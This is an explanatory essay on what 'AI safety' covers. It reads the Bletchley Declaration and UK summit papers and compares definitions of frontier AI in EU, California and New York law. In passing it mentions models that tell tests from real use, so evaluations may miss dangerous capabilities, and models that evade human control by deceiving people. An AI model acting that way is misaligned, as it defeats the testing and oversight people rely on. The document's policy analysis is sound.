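# What "AI safety" means: the Bletchley Declaration and the dispute over the term's scope

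## What was the Bletchley summit, and what can "AI safety" refer to?

The UK government convened the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) connect the summit with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in late 2022. Until then the government had left AI to existing regulators, and ChatGPT added to doubts that this was enough. Officials gave their own reasons for the summit in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published before the meeting. They wrote that models many times more powerful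 might arrive soon, that even developers sometimes found the capabilities of such models hard to predict, and that people who wished others harm might get hold of them.

On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries and the EU, without China, alongside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group backed state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*, a legal commentary from the month of the summit, called the Declaration voluntary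 and non-binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the summit declarations as soft law, meaning statements that create no legal duties for the states that make them. A court is unlikely to have to settle what the Declaration's words mean. As a source for the meaning of "AI safety", it is a political text whose authority depends on who chooses to use it.

### The vocabulary

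A model is the trained program, and a system is the product a developer builds around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system because it adds a chat interface, web access and other components.

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing prose, producing images and fixing computer code. A developer trains a foundation model on broad data so that others can adapt it to many uses. The two terms overlap heavily, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a foundation model as a type of general-purpose model. A specialised system, which official texts call "narrow AI", does one task or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. "Frontier AI" means, roughly,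 the most capable AI of its day, though definitions use different tests for it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, noted that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI system's capabilities, for instance in a cyberattack. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the intentions of its developers or users and that nobody can readily correct. Sources differ on how bad things must get before "loss of control" applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gathers several other definitions, from a failure of human oversight to an AI that actively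 undermines it, and adds that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted enough of what they depend on.

Alignment is the tendency of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This definition does not specify whose intentions count. For example, a sales chatbot that follows its developer's instructions against its user's interests is aligned with the developer but not with the user.

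A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens human survival or humanity's long-term future. A pandemic that killed ten million people, for example, would be catastrophic but not existential. The physicist Stephen Hawking was describing an existential risk when he warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

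AI ethics is the research community concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. British policy before the summit usually focused on the same issues. Ritchie and colleagues describe a House of Commons committee that worried about biased systems in 2016, and a House of Lords committee that in 2018 judged the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, yet still pressing. Both outlooks were represented at Bletchley. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and the Alignment Research Center, which works on whether advanced systems will do what humans intend.

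### A property, a policy goal and a research field

Part of the confusion over "AI safety" comes from people using the term for different kinds of things, not from how broad it is.

"AI safety" can name a property of a system, as when an engineer calls a bridge safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a safe system avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and is judged by how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. A chatbot that never errs with ordinary users but gives a recipe for poison to anyone who disguises the request well enough is unsafe by the report's definition, but arguably safe and only insecure by the paper's.

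"AI safety" can also refer to a policy goal. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government acknowledged that the term had no universally agreed definition and suggested that it was "best considered as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. A government can pursue this goal without changing any AI system. For example, one defence against AI-assisted biological attacks is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person with a dangerous design cannot buy the material to make it.

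"AI safety" can also refer to a research field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from a simple account in which the field seeks to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Research in the field can succeed without making any system safer. For example, evaluators have found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which means that a test may miss a dangerous capability. That result is important for the field, but publishing it did not make any model safer.

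These senses matter for the dispute because a sentence such as "bias is not an AI safety issue" can mean different things. It might mean that a biased system can still be safe, that a different government office should deal with bias, or that a different group of researchers studies it. An official who believes another office should handle bias can still think a biased system is unsafe. How to divide the work and what makes a system safe are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other.

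### Narrow in which respect?

A definition of "AI safety" can independently limit the systems, the harms and the methods it includes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the systems, concentrating on risks from frontier general-purpose AI, but it covers harms ranging from biological weapons to job losses and loneliness among users of AI companions. The UK government limited both the systems and the harms its summit covered. It focused on misuse and loss of control and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums, even where frontier systems were the cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see both limits in AI safety researchers' habit of describing their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. They see a separate limit on methods in the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which engineers apply to things like aircraft and chemical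 plants.

Four cases show how the cuts by systems and by harms interact.

| | Catastrophic harm | Harm short of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier general-purpose model** | A frontier model helps someone carry out a biological attack | A frontier chatbot gives biased advice |
| **Specialised or lower-performing system** | A biological design tool helps someone make a dangerous pathogen | A simple scoring model wrongly denies people benefits |

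The evidence for these cases is uneven, and none of it comes from an actual attack. For the case of the frontier model and the biological attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Other trials measured how much AI helps people with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. One recent trial found substantial help compared with internet access alone, while earlier and smaller ones found little or none. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

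Biased advice, by contrast, is already documented. The same experts list inaccurate and biased medical information among the failures of general-purpose systems, and cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

The benefits case involves the simplest technology. Suppose an agency fits a small statistical model to past claims and stops payment to everyone who scores above a threshold. The 2018 Lords committee had such decisions in mind when it recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell people that AI was making "significant or sensitive decisions". But even a very broad definition of AI safety may not cover simpler systems than this. The UK government counted software as AI only if it was "adaptable" and "autonomous", and a formula that a clerk wrote by hand might be neither.

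Biological design tools have already shown some of the capabilities that would make the remaining case dangerous. Researchers used one biological model to generate a substantially modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Earlier, researchers made trivial changes to a tool that chemists used to make molecules less toxic, and got it to produce more toxic ones. In a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

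A definition that covers only frontier general-purpose models excludes the bottom row, which contains the design tool and the scoring model, but keeps the biased chatbot. A definition can also select systems by something other than generality. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo on how to organise later summits, defines "advanced AI" as general-purpose or specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones available. That definition includes a leading design tool, and of the four cases it clearly excludes only the scoring model. Which row a design tool belongs in is also debatable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes some biological models, such as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology.

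A definition that covers only catastrophic harm excludes the right-hand column, which contains the biased chatbot and the wrongly denied benefits, but includes the design tool, however specialised it is. The British focus on misuse and loss of control gives the same result for these four cases, but it would also cover a fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails, which is misuse but not a catastrophe. The definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, taken literally, gives the opposite result for the four cases. It covers only unintended harm, so it excludes the left-hand column, because a biological attacker intends the harm, and includes the biased chatbot and the scoring model.

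The boundary between the columns is also less firm than it looks in a table. A wrong decision about benefits hurts one household, but the same error repeated across a country could ruin a great many. Some participants at Bletchley suggested that the wider societal risks of AI might threaten democracy, human rights and equality. The word "catastrophic" does not specify how much accumulated harm is enough to qualify, so that remains a matter of judgement.

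In its strictest form, the narrow scope limits "AI safety" to catastrophic harm from frontier general-purpose systems. Only the case that combines a frontier model with a biological attack meets both conditions. The broad scope includes all four cases because it covers any harm from any AI system. Both sides therefore count the top left cell of the table as AI safety, but they disagree about the other three.

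A definition that is narrow by method keeps every cell but excludes some of the work within each. If only technical changes to a model count as AI safety, then training a frontier model to refuse requests about pathogens counts, but screening DNA orders does not. In the benefits case, correcting the scoring model counts, but giving claimants a quick appeal to a human official does not, even though the appeal might restore more payments. Participants at Bletchley touched on this when they discussed testing systems in deployment as well as in development, on the grounds that some risks depend on the setting. Safety engineering covers more than the model. Some of its methods examine how machines, operators and surroundings interact, so an engineer could treat an official who never overrules the score as part of the hazard. But these methods require someone to specify which outcomes count as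 harm, and people often disagree about that when a chatbot gives biased advice.

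## Does the Bletchley Declaration define AI safety?

The Bletchley Declaration defines "frontier" AI but not "AI safety". The phrase "AI safety" appears four times in the body of the text published by the UK government, each time without explanation: once in the name of future AI Safety Summits, once in a plan to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", and twice in "frontier AI safety". "Safe" and "safety" also appear separately, referring to all AI in some paragraphs and to the most advanced models in others. Supporters of a broad meaning and supporters of a narrow one can therefore both quote the Declaration, though the quotations do not support the two meanings equally well.

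### Safety in the opening paragraphs

The countries began by affirming that AI should be safe, "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They applied this to AI in general, at every stage from design to use, however capable the system. This sentence is the document's strongest support for the view that AI safety concerns all AI systems.

The sentence is less clear about which harms count. It could mean that being human-centric, trustworthy and responsible is part of what makes AI safe, in which case a system that treated people unfairly would be unsafe. Or it could limit how countries make AI safe, so that a government could not, for example, justify spying on every user as a safety measure. Further down, the signatories wrote of "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", which makes safety sound like an extra quality that a trustworthy system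 might still lack. The drafters probably had no settled view of how safety relates to the other qualities, since the two passages word the relationship differently.

The second paragraph of the Declaration covers everyday uses of AI in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. In it, the countries affirmed the need for "the safe development of AI", again without limiting this to advanced models. A simple scoring model that wrongly denies people benefits would fit this paragraph much better than a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen.

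In the third paragraph, the countries recognised that AI poses significant risks in those same areas. They listed what needs attention: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. They called all of these issues "critically important" and said that addressing them was urgent, so they did not rank safety above bias or privacy.

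The list is some evidence that "safety" meant less than the prevention of all harm, since the drafters would not have needed to list bias and privacy separately if the word covered them. But this evidence is fairly weak, because other items on the list overlap. Bias mitigation is largely a way of achieving fairness, most people would count fairness as part of ethics, and regulation is a tool for dealing with the other items.

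The list also doesn't support the idea that AI safety is about frontier systems. At most, it suggests that safety covers only some kinds of harm. The systems in question are still the ones people encounter when they look for a job or see a doctor.

### How a narrow definition comes out of the text

The fourth paragraph of the Declaration opens with the claim that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. The word "particular" implies that AI has other safety risks, which arise away from the frontier, just as saying that particular fire risks arise in kitchens implies that there are fire risks elsewhere.

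The Bletchley Declaration then defined the frontier, roughly as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, plus some specialised systems. It described two sources of risk, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributed these problems partly to capabilities that people do not fully understand and so find hard to predict. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems worsening other risks such as disinformation.

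Even this paragraph does not limit safety to catastrophic harm, as the strictest form of the narrow scope does. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which includes serious harm that is not catastrophic. The word "existential" does not appear in the Declaration.

After the fourth paragraph, the commitments become more specific, and most concern frontier AI. For the "broad range of risks posed by AI", the countries promised to cooperate through existing international forums and other initiatives. For the risks most likely to come from frontier AI, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and bring in more countries. They said that safety matters throughout the life of any AI system, but that developers of frontier systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for it. Their closing agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk" covers evaluation metrics,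 tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise. To carry it out, they agreed to support an international network of "scientific research on frontier AI safety".

A reader can assemble the narrow definition from two of these passages. The fourth paragraph refers to systems that match or exceed today's most advanced models, and are therefore at or beyond the state of the art. The research clause refers to science. Together they give "the scientific study of the safety of systems at or beyond the state of the art". That fairly describes the research the countries agreed to support, but it defines "AI safety" only if the reader drops "frontier" from "frontier AI safety". The declaration uses the full phrase twice, and "frontier" would have been redundant if "AI safety" had already meant the safety of frontier systems.

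Defenders of the narrow reading have one reasonable reply, which is that the signatories may have treated AI safety risk and frontier risk as interchangeable. The first agenda item refers to "AI safety risks of shared concern" without the word "frontier", even though the whole agenda is about frontier risk. However, the words that introduce the agenda already limit every item in it, so the drafters did not need to repeat "frontier". The same item also places the work within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI", which suggests that they knew they were dealing with only part of the subject.

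The narrow reading is stronger as an account of what governments agreed to do under the name of AI safety, because most of the specific new work is about frontier systems. Two early commentaries on the Declaration make most sense when read as addressing that question. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study of government AI safety bodies, quotes the opening sentence about all AI and then adds that safety, in the context of the Declaration, "is related to" the significant risks at the frontier. This correctly describes the Declaration's emphasis, but safety can be related to frontier risks without being limited to them. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the text on the day of its release as international consensus that frontier systems pose significant risks. The text supports his claim, which does not depend on any definition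 of safety.

A week after the summit, British ministers told both Houses that the Declaration had established "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI" and its risks, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They did not claim that the countries had agreed on a definition of "AI safety".

### Which specialised systems are at the frontier?

The Declaration's definition of "frontier" is also ambiguous. It covers general-purpose models and, between two dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The requirement to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" comes after the second dash, so it is unclear whether specialised systems have to meet it too.

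If they do, a specialised system is at the frontier only when it is both potentially harmful and as capable as the best models available. An old tool for designing molecules would fall outside the definition, even if someone could use it to design a poison. Later definitions, such as Velasco and colleagues' "advanced AI", have taken this form, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly refers to models at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains".

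The requirement may instead apply only to general-purpose models. The punctuation favours this reading, because the words about specialised systems are set between dashes, and without them the requirement directly follows the description of general-purpose models. A specialised system would then need only to be "relevant" and capable of causing harm, even if it was far less capable than the most advanced models. Taken literally, this could include even the benefits scoring model, since wrongly stopping someone's payments is a harm. Only the word "relevant" could exclude it, and the signatories did not specify what a system must be relevant to. They may have meant relevant to misuse and loss of control, which are the subjects of the Declaration's next sentence.

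| System | If "match or exceed" covers specialised systems | If it covers only general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose model | Frontier | Frontier |
| Lower-performing general-purpose chatbot | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| Leading biological design tool | Frontier, if the comparison is with other models at the same task | Frontier |
| Old tool that can design toxic molecules | Not frontier | Frontier |
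| Benefits scoring model | Not frontier | Frontier only if "relevant" |

The condition in the third row is necessary because whether a design tool "matches" chatbots depends on which abilities one compares. The tool may be better than every chatbot at designing proteins but unable to write a letter.

UK government papers from before the summit support the reading in which specialised systems do not have to match the best models. The government's introduction to the summit defined frontier AI as general-purpose only, and treated specialised systems as a separate group that might also deserve attention because some have "potentially dangerous capabilities". *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the government released a week before the meeting, contains a diagram of the summit's scope. The scope includes frontier AI, such as cutting-edge language models, and "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities",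 such as models for bioengineering. It excludes low-risk specialised systems and general-purpose models below the frontier. Officials therefore selected general-purpose models by capability and specialised systems by danger. The awkward sentence in the Declaration looks like an attempt to fit both tests into one definition.

The British drafters probably meant this, but their intention does not settle what the Declaration means. Twenty-seven other countries and the EU also agreed to the text, and they were not obliged to interpret it using the UK's diagram.

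On either reading, the inserted clause makes "frontier" broader than it was in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper from four months before the summit. That paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and it explicitly excluded specialised models, even dangerous ones. The Declaration includes at least some specialised models, so it is a mistake to summarise its "frontier" as general-purpose AI alone.

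### What the British summit papers add

The Declaration does not define "AI safety", but the UK government's introduction to the summit does. It describes the term broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. Under a later heading, on the summit's focus and objectives, the government chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Officials reasoned that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier, or occasionally from very specific specialised systems, while other processes were already dealing with wider risks such as bias. They were choosing topics for one meeting, which does not imply that bias falls outside AI safety, and they added that they did not mean to play down its importance.

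Under the introduction's definition, "frontier AI safety" in the Declaration would mean preventing and mitigating harms from frontier AI. The research network could then study a frontier chatbot that gives biased advice as well as one that helps with a biological attack. The signatories did not adopt this definition, but it fits their wording at least as well as a definition limited to misuse and loss of control.

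The discussion paper shows what that broader subject might include. It divides the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, though it states that it does not represent government policy. The societal harms include the spread of false information, disruption to labour markets, and bias. The paper warns, for instance, that deleting race and gender from training data usually fails to remove bias, because a model can infer them from names and places.

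They also described discrimination caused by a biased model as "a kind of alignment problem", since the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. On that view, even the Declaration's fourth paragraph, which best supports a narrow reading, might cover some bias, because the signatories worried there about control and "alignment with human intent". That would be a stretch, though, since a biased model that its developer can quickly retrain is not out of control in any ordinary sense.

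The UK government's discussion paper for the summit covers a narrower range of AI systems than the summit itself. It excludes powerful specialised systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the protein structure predictor AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3, because they cannot do a wide enough variety of tasks. Yet a diagram in the same paper puts dangerous specialised systems within the summit's scope. The paper also discusses specialised systems elsewhere. Its section on biological weapons covers AlphaFold2 and the protein design tool RFDiffusion, because a general-purpose model can operate such tools and make them easier to use. Its section on loss of control gives examples of misaligned systems already causing harm, namely recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. These are specialised systems,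 and the harms are not catastrophic.

Discussions at the summit ranged about as widely. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables held on the first day, three of which dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. Participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out from future models. Participants in the session on integrating frontier AI into society used the word "existential" to describe a threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and called for model tests to include "societal metrics". In another session, policymakers wanted action on existing as well as emerging risks.

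The roundtable for scientists is the most relevant to the term's meaning, because it discussed technical solutions for "frontier AI safety", a phrase that also appears in the Declaration's research clause. Participants proposed off switches that nobody could remove and new designs that are safe from the start. They also wanted to understand the risks of current models and to use methods from social science, because they saw this as a "sociotechnical challenge", meaning one that involves people and institutions as well as machines. So scientists at the summit did not limit "frontier AI safety" to engineering work on future catastrophes. However, these summaries are weak evidence of what the signatories meant, because the UK published them as chair of the summit, they do not attribute views to individuals, and many of the people in the room did not represent a government.

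British officials also occasionally used "safety" in a way that can be read more narrowly. A notice on model testing from the summit's second day, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), announced tests for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". The more plausible reading is that these three categories overlap and officials were trying to leave nothing out. A strict reading would separate safety from societal harms such as bias, and from national security threats such as an AI-assisted biological attack, which most advocates of the narrow scope regard as a central safety problem.

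In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government commissioned a scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a "narrowly defined scope" of research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. Officials presented this as a way to complement work elsewhere, such as at the United Nations. Like the summit's agenda, the scope limited a particular piece of work and did not define "AI safety".

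### Did the signatories stretch "safety" to cover every value?

The philosopher John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought the Declaration stretched the concept of safety beyond avoiding catastrophe and threats to life and limb. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), a collection of reactions from the day after the summit, he wrote that safety now included human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on matters such as poverty and health, or "pretty much all values under the sun". He partly welcomed this, hoping it meant that governments had recognised the focus on existential risk as too restrictive, but he also wondered whether "safety" was just a neutral word that rival factions could unite around. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic*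 (2024), he made the same complaint and called the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns".

The Declaration mentions many values, as he says, but it mostly does not present them as parts of safety. The Sustainable Development Goals appear once, in the second paragraph, as something AI could help achieve. Human rights appear three times: as an aim of international cooperation, as something else AI could promote, and in the third paragraph's list, which has safety and the protection of human rights as separate items.

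Tasioulas has some support from the declaration's opening sentence, which can be read as making human-centric and responsible AI part of safe AI. He also has some from its name, since the UK government's summary as chair called the text "the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety". That name implies that everything in the document is a safety issue only if it describes the whole document, but a document can cover more than the subject in its title, and this one opens with the benefits of AI. His later criticism, that the list of concerns has no structure, is easier to defend.

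On the same Oxford page, Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the opposite complaint. He wrote that the summit had defined safety "narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity, and terrorism", and so had ignored years of research on the harms of existing systems. This would be wrong about the Declaration, whose signatories mentioned neither existential risk nor terrorism and called bias and privacy critically important. But Mittelstadt was writing about the summit, and his description is much closer to the British agenda of misuse and loss of control. Even in that agenda, officials had narrowed the meeting's topics while keeping a broad definition of AI safety. The two scholars reached opposite conclusions partly because Tasioulas was judging the text and Mittelstadt was judging the choice of topics.

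Fearnley and Habli (2025) use Tasioulas's comment as evidence in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue that "safety" in AI has gradually spread beyond its meaning in safety science, the engineering discipline that studies how to prevent accidents. Their baseline is a common definition from that field, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Under this definition, an AI-assisted biological attack or a cyberattack on a hospital would clearly be a matter of safety, but unfairness and loss of privacy would count only if they led to one of the listed harms. The definition is therefore closer to Tasioulas's "life and limb" than to the broad British one.

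The Bletchley documents are weaker evidence of this spread than Fearnley and Habli suggest. Fearnley and Habli quote Tasioulas to illustrate the disputes that a broader concept has caused. His comment does show that people were arguing, but the Declaration lists human rights beside safety, not under it. They also say the discussion paper argues that safe AI systems "should be assessed according to" societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The paper uses those three headings to organise a chapter on the risks of frontier AI and doesn't propose them as a test of whether a system is safe. The introduction to the summit would have been better evidence, because there officials explicitly extended "AI safety" to many types of harm, including economic ones.

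## Which systems count as frontier AI?

Governments and researchers use three main tests to decide which systems are "frontier AI". A relative test includes models that are as capable as the best available. A danger test includes models that could do severe harm. A compute test includes models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A model can pass one test and fail the others, so two people who both limit "AI safety" to frontier AI may have different systems in mind.

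### Matching "today's most advanced models"

The Bletchley Declaration sets a relative test for general-purpose models, which must "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models" to count as frontier AI. The signatories did not specify whether "today" meant November 2023 or the day someone applies the definition.

The choice makes a large difference to a model like GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it was still among the most advanced models when the countries agreed the Declaration. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The scores rank Astra above GPT-4, but the scale has no meaningful zero,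 so they can't be used to calculate how many times more capable Astra is.

If "today" means November 2023, the bar stays at about 125.8, and every general-purpose model that reaches it is frontier AI, including many cheap models that nobody would now call advanced. If "today" moves with time, the bar in September 2026 was about 167. GPT-4 was 41 points below that, so it no longer counts as frontier AI, although it is as capable as it was during the summit.

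The moving interpretation is more natural. The signatories planned to sustain their understanding of the risks "as capabilities continue to increase", which would be an odd aim if they had fixed the frontier in 2023. But a moving test also needs to allow some margin below the leader. Taken literally, "match or exceed" might leave Astra as the only frontier model on the day it set the record, excluding even a rival that scored one point less. The plural "models" suggests that the signatories meant a leading group, but they did not specify how far behind the leader a member could be.

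A single score also hides differences between abilities. Suppose one model is the best at writing software but mediocre at biology, and another is the reverse. Neither qualifies if a frontier model must match the leaders at everything, but both do if matching them at one thing is enough, and so might a model that is ahead only at translating poetry.

### Capabilities that could do severe harm

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 others, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. Such risks include significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or accident. Examples in the paper include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and one that evades human control by deceiving people.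 The paper says it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous".

The word "could" matters in this definition because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to take many precautions before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. A test that required proof of danger would have come too late. They suggested that regulators assume the next generation of state-of-the-art models might qualify, so in practice they used a model's rank as a rough guide to its danger.

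The two tests still give different results. The paper said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that threatened public safety so severely. By that standard, GPT-4 was probably not a frontier model in July 2023, but it clearly met the Declaration's test four months later.

One advantage of a danger test over a moving relative test is that a model does not leave the category because a competitor releases something better. The same paper argues that once researchers have found some dangerous systems, they will be able to recognise training runs likely to produce similar capabilities, even when the resulting model is not state of the art. A danger test applied consistently would therefore come to cover models behind the frontier as evidence accumulated.

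This definition is hard to apply because it requires evidence of what a model "could" do. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, and two experts may interpret the same results differently. The paper acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

The paper also excludes specialised models for reasons largely unrelated to how dangerous they are. It leaves out even the drug-discovery tool that researchers used to design more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. The argument for leaving such systems out is that their developers usually intend or at least foresee the harm, so existing laws, or more targeted ones, can hold them liable. That is a reasonable way to divide up regulation, but it gives no reason to think that specialised systems are safe.

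### Training compute in the law

Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, preferably before they spend heavily on training a model. Legislators have therefore turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this number in advance, but it can only guess how capable or dangerous the finished model will be.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses "systemic risk". The Act uses "systemic risk" to name its category of models, where other texts use "frontier AI".

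The EU's test depends on capability as well as compute. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the same law, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, which is almost the Declaration's wording. The recital treats compute as an approximation of capability, so the threshold stands in for a comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can operate. A moderately capable model used by half of Europe's population might therefore qualify.

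California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's 2025 law, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune therefore qualifies, although neither stage would have been enough alone.

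New York adopted the same definition after first enacting a different one. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered smaller models made from them by distillation, which means training a small model with the help of a large one so that it gains similar capabilities. *An Act to amend the general business law*, an amendment that the New York State Assembly received in January 2026, replaced this definition with California's wording. The governor signed the amendment in March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

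The amended definition dropped the distillation clause, so a distilled model appears to count only if its own training passed 10^26 operations. Yet it might be nearly as capable as the model it was distilled from after a small fraction of the training. A test based on danger would treat both models alike if both could help someone make a weapon.

Both states also impose some duties only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted this threshold in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Two companies could therefore train equally dangerous models but face different obligations if only one exceeds the threshold.

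The table applies the tests to GPT-4 as it stands today and to a hypothetical open model from 2026 that outscores GPT-4 after only 5 × 10^24 training operations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates usually put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Test | GPT-4 in late 2026 | Small 2026 model that outscores GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed", fixed at November 2023 | Frontier | Frontier |
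| "Match or exceed", moving with time | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| Danger | Only if it could do severe harm | Only if it could do severe harm |
| EU presumption, above 10^25 | Probably covered | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it |
| California and New York, above 10^26 | Not frontier | Not frontier |

The EU's presumption covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. This can happen under any compute threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

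### What happens when the threshold gets old?

A fixed threshold also becomes too inclusive as computing gets cheaper and ordinary developers pass it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) had reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the old threshold.

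The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects "the state of the art". Raising it would repeat the problem with GPT-4. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, for example, models between the old and new thresholds would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though they were as capable as before. That would make sense if the purpose is to watch the leading developers, but if it is to watch dangerous models, the Commission would first need evidence that the models no longer covered by the presumption were harmless.

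California's law has a similar mechanism. Every year from 2027, a state department must recommend whether to change the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must also consider whether a company can determine its status early and whether outsiders can verify that status. These are good reasons to keep using compute, but they concern how easy the test is to apply and have no bearing on whether it identifies the dangerous models.

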